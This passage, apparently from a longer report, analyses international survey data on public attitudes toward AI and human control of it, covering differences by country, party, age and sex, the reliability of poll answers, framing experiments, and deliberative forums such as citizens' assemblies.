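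Most international surveys on AI ask about excitement, worry or trust, and few ask about control. For example, Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) draws on daily surveys in more than 40 countries that ask how much people trust an AI brand to do the right thing. Someone could trust a company completely and still want its AI to have an off switch.

### Where people like AI and where they don't

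Gallup's latest international poll found that more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In 25 countries, most adults who had heard of AI thought it would improve their daily lives.

That finding seems at first to conflict with the 25-country survey by Pew Research Center, in which no more than three in ten adults in any country were mainly excited. The answer options probably explain much of the difference. Pew's respondents could say they were equally concerned and excited, and 42% did in the median country, compared with 34% mainly concerned and 16% mainly excited. Many people in that middle group may lean towards liking AI. Gallup also excluded people who had never heard of AI from some of its results.

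Four other surveys help to show which countries are at each end:

- The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, includes the results.
- Ipsos also worked with Carleton University and a Canadian think tank on a 16-country survey, which Hampson, Samson and Simpson (2025), in *Ipsos Global Survey*, describe.
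- The British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*.
- The pollster Mandate questioned nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries, and an article in Social Europe gives its findings.

| Survey | What it measured | Most favourable | Least favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
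| Ipsos, in Stanford HAI | Excitement and nervousness about AI products | China, Indonesia | North America and Europe |
| Ipsos and Carleton, in Hampson and colleagues | Trust in AI | Middle East and Africa (three-quarters) | North America and western Europe (under a third) |
| Pew Research Center | Concern or excitement about AI in daily life | South Korea (16% mainly concerned) | US, Italy, Australia, Brazil, Greece (about half) |
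| Public First, in GZERO Media | Whether AI will make society better or worse | Nigeria, then Vietnam, India, Brazil | US and Canada, then France, UK, Germany |
| Mandate, in Social Europe | Whether AI's effects on society are already negative | Continental Europe (35% said yes) | US (50%), UK (46%) |

The United States ranks as the most pessimistic country about AI, or close to it, in each survey. Other countries' ranks vary more, partly because the surveys ask different questions. Brazilians, for example, were among the most worried about AI in daily life but among the most hopeful about AI in society.

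Low hostility can reflect indecision rather than enthusiasm. In Mandate's survey, between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or didn't know. Social Europe reasonably concludes that many continental Europeans haven't made up their minds. Nervousness can also grow in countries that look enthusiastic. Ipsos found that the share of Indians who said AI products made them nervous rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the largest increase in any country, while excitement there rose by only two.

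### Questions closer to control

In September 2026, Politico asked people in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States to choose between slowing AI down and building more powerful models. The Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az reports that 45.1% to 50.8% of respondents, depending on the country, thought AI had gone far enough and should slow down to reduce the risks, while 30.6% to 39.8% preferred more powerful models for their potential benefits. Slowing down led by at least five points in every country.

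The six countries were less than six points apart on slowing down AI. Mandate found a 15-point gap between Americans and continental Europeans on whether AI was already harming society. The two surveys covered different sets of countries, but they suggest that people who disagree about AI's effects so far can still agree about what to do next. A German who has seen no harm from AI and an American who thinks the harm has begun might both want to slow down because nobody knows what the next models will do. All six countries are rich Western democracies, though, so the agreement may not hold elsewhere.

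Politico also asked about the risk of AI destroying humanity. Depending on the country, 55% to 65% called it almost inevitable, substantial or moderate, while 22% to 33% thought it very low or nonexistent. Landymore (2026) reported the American result under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, which overstates it. On average, about 26% of people in the six countries chose "moderate", and without them the total would drop below 40%. Many of them probably aren't terrified, although a moderate risk of extinction is a good reason to be.

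AI seems less pressing to people when they have to compare it with other dangers. YouGov gave people in several Western countries a list of possible causes of human extinction and asked them to pick the three most likely. Only 9% to 16% picked robots or AI, compared with 53% to 65% for nuclear war.

The Public First poll provides some evidence from poorer countries, since its sample included Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam. Just over a third of respondents named AI development as one of their biggest worries for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Loss of human control over advanced AI was one of the most common fears, along with job loss and misuse, and many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control". They seem to have raised this unprompted, which makes it better evidence than agreement with a pollster's statement.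 But GZERO Media gives no breakdown by country, so many of these answers could have come from Americans and Canadians.

Few surveys outside North America and Europe include direct questions about human control of AI. One exception is the nine-country study of military AI. Chinese respondents in that study also objected to machines making life-and-death decisions without human control, though less strongly than respondents in the other eight countries.

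### Why countries might differ

Income is the most common explanation for the differences between countries. GZERO Media links optimism in developing countries to hopes that AI will bring growth and opportunity, and pessimism in rich ones to fears for office and entry-level jobs. Hampson and colleagues add that people in emerging economies see AI as a way to get better health care, financial services and public services. Someone who lives a day's travel from a doctor, for example, has more to gain from a chatbot's medical advice than someone who lives near a clinic.

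South Korea and Singapore are rich too, but South Koreans were the least concerned people in the 25-country survey, and Singaporeans were more excited than nervous in the Ipsos one. Expectations about jobs may fit the pattern better than income does. According to Stanford HAI, more than 60% of people in Japan, South Korea, India, Mexico and Nigeria expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, while 67% of Americans and 68% of Canadians expected it to eliminate jobs and disrupt industries. Japan and South Korea have shrinking workforces, which may make automation more welcome there.

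Trust in government could also matter, since people may worry less about a technology if they expect the government to regulate it competently. In figures from Stanford HAI, only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country included, compared with 81% of Singaporeans. Pew Research Center found a similar link among individuals, with AI enthusiasts more likely to trust their own country to regulate it. But the cause could run the other way, since people who already like AI may demand little of a regulator and so find it easy to trust one.

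Another possibility is that people come to like AI by using it. Mandate found that 65% of Spaniards used a chatbot every week, compared with 47% of Americans and 37% of Britons, and the two English-speaking countries were also the most negative. Social Europe suggests that scepticism keeps Britons and Americans away from AI, because they hear about it too often for ignorance to explain their low use. The American trend supports this reading, since the share of Americans who were mainly excited about AI went from 11% to 9% between 2024 and 2026, even though many more tried it in that period. In 2023, YouGov found that frequent users were the most worried about AI ending humanity, so using AI evidently doesn't always reassure people.

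Exposure to AI's downsides may shape opinion more. In the Mandate survey, 63% of Americans said a data centre next door would be bad news, at least twice the share in any of the European countries. Social Europe also argues that the job losses attributed to AI haven't yet begun in Europe. If that is right, Europeans could grow more hostile once those losses begin.

English speakers also share much of their news, which may help explain why YouGov found English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than western European ones, a result that matches Mandate's. An alarming story from San Francisco reaches London or Toronto within hours, whereas a Polish editor has to decide whether it is worth translating. Differences between French and German speakers in Switzerland also suggest that news coverage affects opinion. But about half of Italians, Greeks and Brazilians, who don't share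 a language with Americans, were mainly concerned about AI in 2025. None of these international surveys measured what people had read or watched, so the media explanation is plausible but untested.

### Do the surveys exaggerate the differences?

Some of the variation might have nothing to do with AI. People in some countries agree more readily with whatever a pollster puts to them, but that habit doesn't explain the enthusiasm in Asia. Ipsos asks people whether they agree that AI products make them excited and, separately, whether they agree that the products make them nervous, so a habit of agreeing would raise both figures. In 2025, China and Indonesia had the largest shares of people who were excited but not the largest shares who were nervous, which were below half in both countries. North Americans and Europeans tended to be less excited and more nervous, which a habit of agreeing can't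 explain either. Comparing the two answers wouldn't detect every difference in how people respond, such as a reluctance to sound negative in front of a stranger.

Sampling is a bigger worry, because an online survey can only reach people who are online. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports on an online survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The survey found that people in advanced economies had less training in AI and less knowledge of it than people in emerging ones. Over 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of North America and Europe. But Stanford HAI notes that the Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians as a whole.

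Pew Research Center's results suggest that samples with too many frequent internet users and more educated people make a country look keener on AI than it is. People who used the internet almost constantly were more likely to be mainly excited about AI, and people with less education were generally more concerned. If a third of a country's adults were online a lot and 60% of them welcomed AI, compared with 30% of everyone else, the national figure would be 40%. An online survey that reached only those frequent users would report 60%.

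National differences in the 47-country study remained after adjustment for age and education. Adjusting for these helps, but a Lagos graduate with a laptop differs from a farmer without internet access in many other ways. The finding on workplace use also conflicts with data on whole populations, in which AI adoption rises strongly with a country's income. The finding may therefore be true only of the kind of employee who fills in online surveys.

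Pew avoided this problem in Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey by interviewing people face to face, but many of the people it reached knew little about AI. Only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans had heard or read a lot about it, compared with around half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States. The gap between rich and poor countries is probably real, but smaller than online surveys suggest, and some of the opinions behind it can't be very settled.

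### Liking AI and wanting to control it

None of this shows that Nigerians or Indonesians would let AI make more decisions than Americans would. A question about excitement makes people think about what AI could do for them, not who should overrule it. Someone in Lagos may be excited about AI in local clinics and still assume that a doctor will make the decisions.

The 16-country survey by Ipsos and Carleton comes closest to testing whether enthusiasm for AI conflicts with support for controlling it. A clear majority of respondents thought governments should regulate how companies develop and use AI. Support was strongest in Africa and the Middle East, where views of AI's benefits were also most positive. Hampson and colleagues call this a paradox and explain it by comparing AI to cars, which became safe enough for everyone to use only after traffic laws and speed limits were introduced.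 On this view, the two attitudes are compatible because people who expect to use AI every day have more reason than others to want it regulated.

About half of respondents (51%) had confidence in "narrow" AI, meaning systems for a single task, such as translation or spam filtering. Confidence fell when the survey mentioned artificial general intelligence or "super intelligence". Few people worry about losing control of a spam filter, so their approval of one doesn't show whether they would accept being governed by AI.

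Support for regulation is only indirect evidence of views on human control. Nearly everyone surveyed in India, Kenya and South Africa was worried about how others handled their data, and many may have had privacy law in mind. Enthusiasm for AI is still relevant to delegation. In the nine-country study of military AI, the belief that AI benefits society was the strongest predictor of support for using it in war. I think that people who like AI will probably let it do more, but that most of them still want a human to have the final say. Pollsters could test this by asking Nigerians, Indians and Brazilians the questions they have asked Americans about parole, loans and major decisions.

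### Party and ideology

In the United States, the wish for human control hardly differs by party. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes worries about AI as crossing party lines and reports that 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, too many to be Democrats alone. Even Trump's voters are split on his case for speed. In Politico's poll, 44% of them wanted to slow AI development, while 40% thought the United States shouldn't fall behind other countries even if keeping up brought additional risks.

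Liberals and conservatives have moved apart in their concern about AI ending humanity. YouGov found that since 2023, this concern has risen from 42% to 61% among liberals but has hardly changed among conservatives. Liberals used to be three points less concerned than conservatives and are now 17 points more concerned.

Advances in AI and alarming news stories can't easily explain this by themselves, since conservatives saw the same news about rogue agents. Trump's return to office in January 2025 may have contributed. He has championed the AI industry and rejected a slowdown, which might reassure people who trust him and alarm people who don't. The timing fits, because concern among Americans overall began to rise again after March 2025. If this explanation is right, the gap should shrink or even reverse under a Democratic president who took the same position.

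An American study by Clearer Thinking, a group that studies how people reason and make decisions, found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. The demographic traits it examined explained only 8% of the variance in concern, so they barely help to predict how worried a person is.

This can be reconciled with YouGov's gap. The study combined 16 concerns, which could have hidden a political divide over extinction. Even when two groups differ widely, most of the variation can still be within them. If a country were half liberal and half conservative, and 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned, the variance between the groups would be 0.085² ≈ 0.007. The total variance would be 0.525 × 0.475 ≈ 0.249, so ideology would account for only about 3% of it.

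The left's views on AI vary by country. In Mandate's survey, up to 57% of progressive voters in the United States and Britain saw AI as harmful, but positive and neutral answers outnumbered negative ones among similar voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain. An older survey suggests that left-wing voters may still want stricter rules even where they don't particularly dislike AI. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports on a spring 2024 survey of 11 countries, in which the left wanted tighter regulation of AI at work than the right did. The effect on jobs mattered more than ideology. Demand for strict rules was highest when respondents read that AI would destroy jobs without making firms more profitable, and it fell sharply when they read that AI would also create new jobs. Voters across the political spectrum, including supporters of the radical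 right, responded this way.

### Young people are cooling

In 18 of the 25 countries that Pew Research Center surveyed, older adults were more likely than young adults to be mainly concerned about AI. In Israel, 46% of adults under 35 were mainly excited, compared with 15% of those aged 50 and over. Young people also use AI far more. YouGov found that 70% of Spaniards aged 18 to 24 used it at least weekly in their personal lives, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over.

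Young Americans no longer fit this pattern. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of 18-to-29-year-olds who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026, when the figure for all adults was 39%.

The Public First poll also suggests that young people have become more pessimistic about AI. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that among Americans aged 18 to 24, the share who expected AI to make society better was four points larger than the share who expected it to make society worse in 2025, but 13 points smaller in 2026. Young Britons moved in a similar way. This result is less reliable than Gallup's. If the American sample was about 1,200, an equal share of the total, it would have included only around 140 people aged 18 to 24. The change was 17 points, but the margin of error on a change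 between two samples of that size is about ±20 points. The shift among Americans of all ages is more reliable, and it was also negative. In 2025, 40% expected AI to improve society and 36% expected it to make things worse, but by 2026 the figures were 31% and 40%.

Fear for their careers can't alone explain why young people have a more negative view of AI, because they are no more pessimistic about jobs than other adults. In Gallup's survey, the share of 18-to-29-year-olds who expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year, but 79% of all adults and 84% of those aged 45 to 59 expected the same. Losing a job may still seem worse at the start of a career than at the end. Young adults have also become less trusting of businesses that use AI, and the share with no trust at all in businesses to use it responsibly rose from 29% to 41% in a year.

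Disliking AI's effects doesn't necessarily make young people more supportive of human control, and liking AI doesn't necessarily make Nigerians willing to give up that control. In the Heartland Institute's poll, 41% of voters under 40 backed giving AI authority over most public policy. Some of them may have a low opinion of AI but an even lower opinion of politicians.

### Sex and education

Men were more positive about AI than women in all nine countries covered by Mandate, and Pew Research Center found that women were more likely than men to be mainly concerned about AI in many of the 25 countries it surveyed. Social Europe suggests this is because women are the main victims of deepfakes and AI-fuelled harassment. This may be part of the reason, but Swiss women were also less willing than men to accept AI in medical diagnosis, which doesn't involve deepfakes.

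Men also use AI more. In the YouGov data, 32% of French men and 21% of French women used it at least weekly in their personal lives, compared with 41% of men and 33% of women in the United States. As with countries, we can't tell whether using AI less makes women warier of it or being warier makes them use it less. Clearer Thinking found that only two traits, being a woman and spirituality, helped predict concern about AI, and both effects were very modest.

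People with less education tend to be more concerned about AI and to have heard less about it. They may be more concerned because they expect to gain less from it or know less about what it can do. The pattern could also partly reflect age, since older people in many countries left school earlier than younger generations. To separate the effects of age and education, researchers would have to compare people of the same age with different amounts of schooling.

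## How firm are these opinions?

A pollster who calls about superintelligence may be the first person to raise the subject with the respondent, but most people will answer anyway. Their answer may be a view they would repeat next month or one they formed in a few seconds, and both count the same in the results.

Many people say they have no view when a poll gives them that option. In June 2026, a third of US adults weren't sure whether the United States or China was more advanced in AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). People also disagree about how AI behaves today. In October 2025, Eom, Mackey and colleagues asked 2,519 adults whether systems like ChatGPT "can only do what humans tell them to do" (*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). About 42% agreed, 33% disagreed and 25% chose the midpoint. Someone who thinks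 AI only follows orders may find it hard to imagine what losing control of it would mean.

### Answers without an opinion behind them

Political scientists call such made-up answers non-attitudes. The idea comes mainly from Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people changed sides, but about as many moved in each direction, so the national totals hardly changed. People's answers typically matched about as well after four years as after two. If they had been gradually changing their minds, their answers should have matched less well after four years. Converse proposed that some people had a fixed opinion and the rest guessed each time.

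On a question with two answers, half of the guessers will repeat their earlier answer by chance. So if 30% of people switch sides between interviews, this model implies that 60% were guessing.

*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, which used the same three rounds of interviews, rejected the claim that only 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes. Part of the reason was that someone with a real attitude can still answer differently at different times. A milder theory is that people hold several conflicting thoughts about a subject and answer according to whichever comes to mind. Someone asked about AI might think of *The Terminator* one month and a helpful chatbot the next, and give a different answer each time.

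Guessing would distort some AI polls more than others, because it pulls results towards an even split. When the Future of Life Institute made voters choose, 77% preferred human control and 11% preferred more independence for AI. If guessers split evenly, at most 22% of the sample could have been guessing, since any more would have pushed the smaller side above 11%. Guessing could have had a larger effect on the finding that 35% of young voters would let AI control the world's largest militaries. If 30% of all the young voters polled guessed and split evenly, they would account for 15 of those 35 percentage points.

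People with no settled view may not split evenly between the answers. "Human control" sounds like the safe answer, and someone who has never thought about the subject could easily pick it for that reason alone.

### Agreeing and clicking

The survey by Eom and colleagues included two nearly opposite statements, which allows a rough estimate of how much acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with any statement, affects results. About 45% agreed that using AI in science and technology would improve the average person's life, but only 35% disagreed that it would make life worse. Meanwhile, 35% agreed that it would make life worse, but only 26% disagreed that it would improve life. Agreeing with a statement was therefore about ten points more common than rejecting its opposite. Not all of that gap is bias, since a thoughtful person might expect AI to make life better in some ways and worse in others.

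Subtracting ten points from the 86% who wanted an off switch would still leave a large majority. Acquiescence also can't be the only reason that figure was so high. In the same poll, the AI Policy Institute asked whether people supported or opposed three oversight proposals, without offering an alternative. Support was lower, from 59% to 71%, even though people who say yes to everything should have raised those results too.

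Careless answers are a particular problem in opt-in panels, where volunteers often earn a little money for each survey and have a reason to hurry. The AI Policy Institute gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, but not every pollster does this. Dreksler and colleagues report that 43% of 112 AI opinion surveys in a database ending in 2023 used online samples without quotas or adjustments, and only 18% used probability samples.

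If 6% of respondents click at random on "agree", "disagree" or "not sure", they add two percentage points to each answer. That hardly affects a majority of 83%, but it could account for half of the 4% who disagreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. The least trustworthy results in this field are small percentages for startling views, such as the 7% to 9% who called human extinction good.

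### Does human-like language change people's views?

If people compose their answers on the spot, the way an article describes AI might influence those answers. Journalists and companies often write as if AI thinks, decides and wants things, and critics worry that this gives readers the wrong idea of it. Hou, Hao and colleagues tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). In the first half of 2026, they recruited Americans without a background in computer science through the website Prolific. Participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles, and then answered more questions. The researchers kept the 815 of 900 participants who got at least seven of nine comprehension questions right.

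Participants were randomly assigned to read about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (which choose what a shopper or viewer sees next). Each set of articles came in two versions with the same content, one in human-like terms and one in plain terms. For example, the human-like version stated that nobody fully understood "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version mentioned only "the mechanisms behind them". A separate group read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

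To measure views on losing control, the researchers asked people to rate on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed with three statements before reading and three different ones afterwards.

| Articles | Readers | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain wording | 162 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | −0.75 |
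| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 190 | −0.69 |
| Catastrophic risks | 97 | −0.14 |

The later statements were harder to agree with, so the negative numbers aren't evidence that reading calmed people down. One of the earlier statements was that AI can influence people's opinions, while one of the later ones was that humans may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. The groups can still be compared because everyone saw the same statements.

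Averaged over both technologies, agreement fell by 0.52 points with human-like wording and 0.55 with plain wording. Using a Bayes factor, Hou and colleagues found that the data were about seven times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it had the sort of effect they considered plausible. For language models alone the ratio was 1.9, which they treat as inconclusive, so human-like descriptions of chatbots might still have a small effect.

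The subject of the articles seems to have mattered more than the wording. Agreement fell by about 0.35 points among people who read about language models and 0.72 among those who read about recommendation systems. That gap is three times the largest gap between two versions of the same articles, and too large to be explained by chance. Someone who has just read about Netflix suggestions is probably thinking of them when asked whether humans could lose control of "AI systems". Most polls don't specify a kind of AI, so two people who disagree about control may be thinking of different systems.

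The articles on catastrophic risks clearly made readers more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. Hou and colleagues couldn't tell whether these articles also changed views on control, because the study compared readers' later answers with their earlier ones. But agreement fell less in this group than in any other, so the articles probably made readers somewhat more worried about losing control.

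Participants read the material in a single session, and 89% of them had already used a chatbot. They had presumably seen plenty of language describing AI in human terms before, so a few more pages may not have added much.

### Autonomy frightens people more than feelings do

An AI's abilities may matter more than the words used for it. Films often give a robot both a will of its own and feelings. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in four experiments with 2,702 US adults, after excluding the roughly 5% who failed an attention check.

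Participants read about Corion, an imaginary office assistant. In versions where Corion was autonomous, it could turn itself on whenever it liked. Once, when a cool breeze blew in, it turned itself on, dropped its calculations and read about wind instead. In versions where Corion was sentient, it felt intense pleasure at the breeze. Other participants read that Corion lacked these abilities. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

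The researchers asked how harmful AI in general might be to people and how well people should treat AI. The table shows how much each description raised the average answers, in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small. The figures for experiments 3 and 4 are calculated from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | Autonomy: perceived harm | Sentience: perceived harm | Autonomy: moral concern | Sentience: moral concern |
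|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | not tested | 0.44 | not tested |
| 2 | 256 | not tested | 0.32 | not tested | 0.24 (could be chance) |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24 | no clear effect | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | no clear effect | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Autonomy made AI seem more threatening in every experiment that tested it. Sentience did so only in experiment 2, where the descriptions didn't say whether Corion was autonomous. Participants who read that Corion had feelings also rated it as much more autonomous, which may be why they found it more threatening. When the descriptions specified both features, sentience no longer affected perceived harm. Both features raised moral concern, but sentience raised it more when the researchers tested them together.

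These results suggest that people have a consistent idea of what makes AI dangerous, and that it involves a loss of human control. But the effect was small. In the largest experiment, a randomly chosen person who had read about an autonomous Corion had only about a 53% chance of being more worried than one who hadn't.

Support for banning advanced AI was harder to shift. Autonomy never changed it, while sentience raised it in one experiment, lowered it in another and made no difference in the largest. People who thought AI was more harmful tended to support bans more, but making AI seem more harmful didn't increase that support. Perhaps opinions about policy are firmer than feelings of threat. But one of the proposed bans was on "AI-enhanced humans", and a story about an office assistant gave people little reason to reconsider that.

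### What people would give up

It is easy to support human control in a poll that mentions no drawbacks, so some pollsters ask whether people would still want safety rules if the rules slowed AI down. In a Gallup survey, about 80% would keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, including 79% of Republicans. Another 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer of these rules, and 11% were unsure.

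Competition with China is a harder test of these opinions, because many people care about it. Forty-three percent of adults told Pew Research Center that it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and another 34% called it somewhat important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that 72% rated the importance of U.S. leadership at least 6 out of 10.

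Most voters still chose safety when they had to choose between it and keeping America's lead over China. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes a Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, in which a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. The firm had found much the same in March 2025, when most voters also wanted to preserve America's lead. A different question can favour the other side. When an older poll by America's New Majority Project asked which was the greater risk to American safety, more people chose Chinese leadership in AI than rapid AI development at home.

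The AI Policy Institute's poll gives a rough idea of how far support for control falls when it involves a trade-off. Between 82% and 86% of voters agreed with the poll's statements about control, which mentioned none. When voters had to choose between a focus on safety review and a focus on AI's opportunities, 69% chose safety review. That is 13 to 17 points lower, although the questions also differed in other ways.

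Support for safety looks weaker still when people have to compare whole policies. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They showed people pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, which varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a difference of 12 points.

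That understates the preference if some pairs had the same aim, because choices within those pairs can't show which aim people prefer. If half the pairs had the same aim, as would happen by chance, people chose safety in about 62% of the rest. That is still a much narrower lead than Gallup's 80% to 9%. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and modest in India, while in China it could have been due to chance.

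All of these questions are about safety rules, which aren't the same as human control, and the downsides they mention are vague. "Slower development" might mean a duller chatbot or a cancer drug that arrives ten years late. When Eom and colleagues asked whether creating AI is wrong regardless of the potential benefits, 26.5% agreed and 49.5% disagreed. Those who didn't agree might accept less human control in return for a large enough medical benefit, but nobody asked them about that trade.

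### The same answers from different pollsters

Polls usually find the majority on the same side, though exact percentages vary, as the five polls on the pace of AI showed. If people were inventing their opinions on the spot, the results might vary more. *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of 1,785 survey questions, groups similar questions together. Concern about superintelligence and loss of control averaged 61.6% over 12 questions from three organisations in ten countries, and support for a six-month pause averaged 59% over six questions asked at four different times.

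According to Converse's theory, national totals can stay the same for years while individuals keep changing their answers, so stable totals aren't conclusive evidence of firm opinions. Most AI polls question new people each time, and only repeated interviews with the same people would show whether they stick to their views. The lopsided results are better evidence of a real preference, at least against the idea that most people answer at random.

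Agreement between the parties is also hard to interpret. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans said companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can control it. Both groups may have thought about the question and reached the same conclusion, or party leaders may not yet have told their voters what to think. The growing gap between liberals and conservatives on extinction risk suggests that some of this agreement could disappear once politicians take clear sides.

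### How much it matters to voters

Few Americans vote on the basis of AI. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters in the November 2026 midterms called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, which left about three in ten for everything else. That spring, only 6% of the senior congressional staffers surveyed in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) had expected AI and data centres to be among voters' top three issues.

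AI is becoming more important to the public, though. Gizmodo reports a poll in which it ranked 29th of 39 issues but had risen more than any other in a year. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* found that 81% of voters thought it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. This is weaker evidence, because it is easy to say a candidate should have a plan for something.

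A low rank probably means that many people have spent little time on the subject and haven't heard the best arguments against their view. A well-funded campaign could change some minds. But people can be quite certain about an issue that never decides their vote. Hardly anyone chooses a president based on whether restaurant cooks should wash their hands, because no candidate opposes it. As long as voters in both parties want humans to control AI, the issue gives them little reason to prefer one candidate to another.

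### Using AI while fearing it

Harbath also reports that 53% of voters use an AI tool at least once a week. Yet Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March 2026 that 55% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. A sceptic might say that anyone seriously worried about AI would stop using it.

It can be sensible to use AI every day and still want the government to restrain the companies that make it, because giving up AI doesn't make people safer. Someone who stops using a chatbot loses its benefits and may fall behind at work, while the company that runs it loses one customer among many millions and keeps building more powerful systems.

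Using a product also doesn't mean consenting to how it is governed. People who keep their money in a bank haven't agreed that banks should write their own rules, and they can want better rules without withdrawing their money. People who use AI don't necessarily think well of its effects, either. In Pew Research Center's June survey, 55% of chatbot users expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, compared with 47% of people who didn't use chatbots.

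Widespread use of AI shows that most people find today's systems tolerable, which is reason to doubt claims that the public wants nothing to do with AI. It is much weaker evidence of what people think about superintelligence, which nobody has been able to try. Customers can choose a chatbot for its price or writing style, but none comes from a company that has promised to stop before building something it can't control.

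## What do people conclude after learning and deliberating?

To find out what people think about AI after some thought, organisers bring a group together, give its members information and access to experts, and let them debate. Connected by Data (2026), a group that promotes public involvement in decisions about data and AI, published over 80 case studies of public participation around AI. Far fewer exercises have dealt with how much AI should do without a person's approval, and technology companies helped organise several of those.

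### How a deliberative poll works

A deliberative poll measures the opinions of the same people before and after they study and discuss a subject. James Fishkin, who directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed the method in the late 1980s. According to the news site Democracy Technologies, organisers have since used it in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions, and it contributed to changing Mongolia's constitution.

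Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe a forum on chatbots that Meta and Stanford held in October 2023. It went through six steps:

1. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States and asked whether they would join an online discussion. About a third were interested.
2. The same interview served as the first survey.
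3. Participants received briefing materials on 38 proposals about how chatbots should treat users, with arguments for and against. An advisory committee had checked the materials.
4. Over a weekend they discussed the proposals by video in small groups. Software managed the queue of speakers, nudged quiet members to talk and stepped in if anyone was rude.
5. Each group agreed on questions for panels of experts with competing views, who answered them in front of everyone.
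6. Participants took a second survey.

Another 1,108 people took both surveys but did not join the discussions. They served as a control group, because opinions can change between surveys for other reasons, such as the news. If support for a proposal rose by six points among participants and by two in the control group, the deliberation would account for about four of the six points.

The comparison with the control group is imperfect because 74% of that group completed the second survey, while only 39% of the people invited to the discussions took part. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be unusually open to changing their minds about them.

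YouGov's panels consist of volunteers too, so this wasn't the random sample that the method calls for. Chang and colleagues think the weighted results generalise to each country's population, which seems too confident. About 9% of the people interviewed took part, and they were probably more interested in AI than the rest. About 60% of the participants had already used ChatGPT, compared with 45% of the Swiss people Baumann and colleagues surveyed that summer.

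### How a citizens' assembly differs

A citizens' assembly ends with recommendations that its members have agreed on, rather than with another survey as in a deliberative poll. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) lists Irish assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion and a French one on climate change among the best-known examples. Organisers invite a random sample of the population, then choose the members by lottery from those who accept. The members have to compromise to find wording that most of them can support, but the final text usually doesn't show how many of them disagreed with a sentence, or how strongly.

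In November 2025, the AI centre of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly for French-speaking Switzerland. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people. Of these, 734 filled in a questionnaire and 177 were willing to attend for four days. A weighted lottery then picked 40 members, balancing age, sex, education and politics. The lottery corrected some imbalances. For example, 49% of the volunteers had a university education, compared with 37.5% of the final members. But the lottery couldn't make up for the absence of the 97.5% of invitees who hadn't replied or couldn't spare two weekends.

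The members spent the first day hearing from an AI researcher and two members of parliament. On the second day they questioned more experts and drew up eight groups of issues, which they cut to five on the third day. They spent the last day writing 20 proposals, which they edited together on a large screen, voting where they disagreed.

### Which exercises were deliberations?

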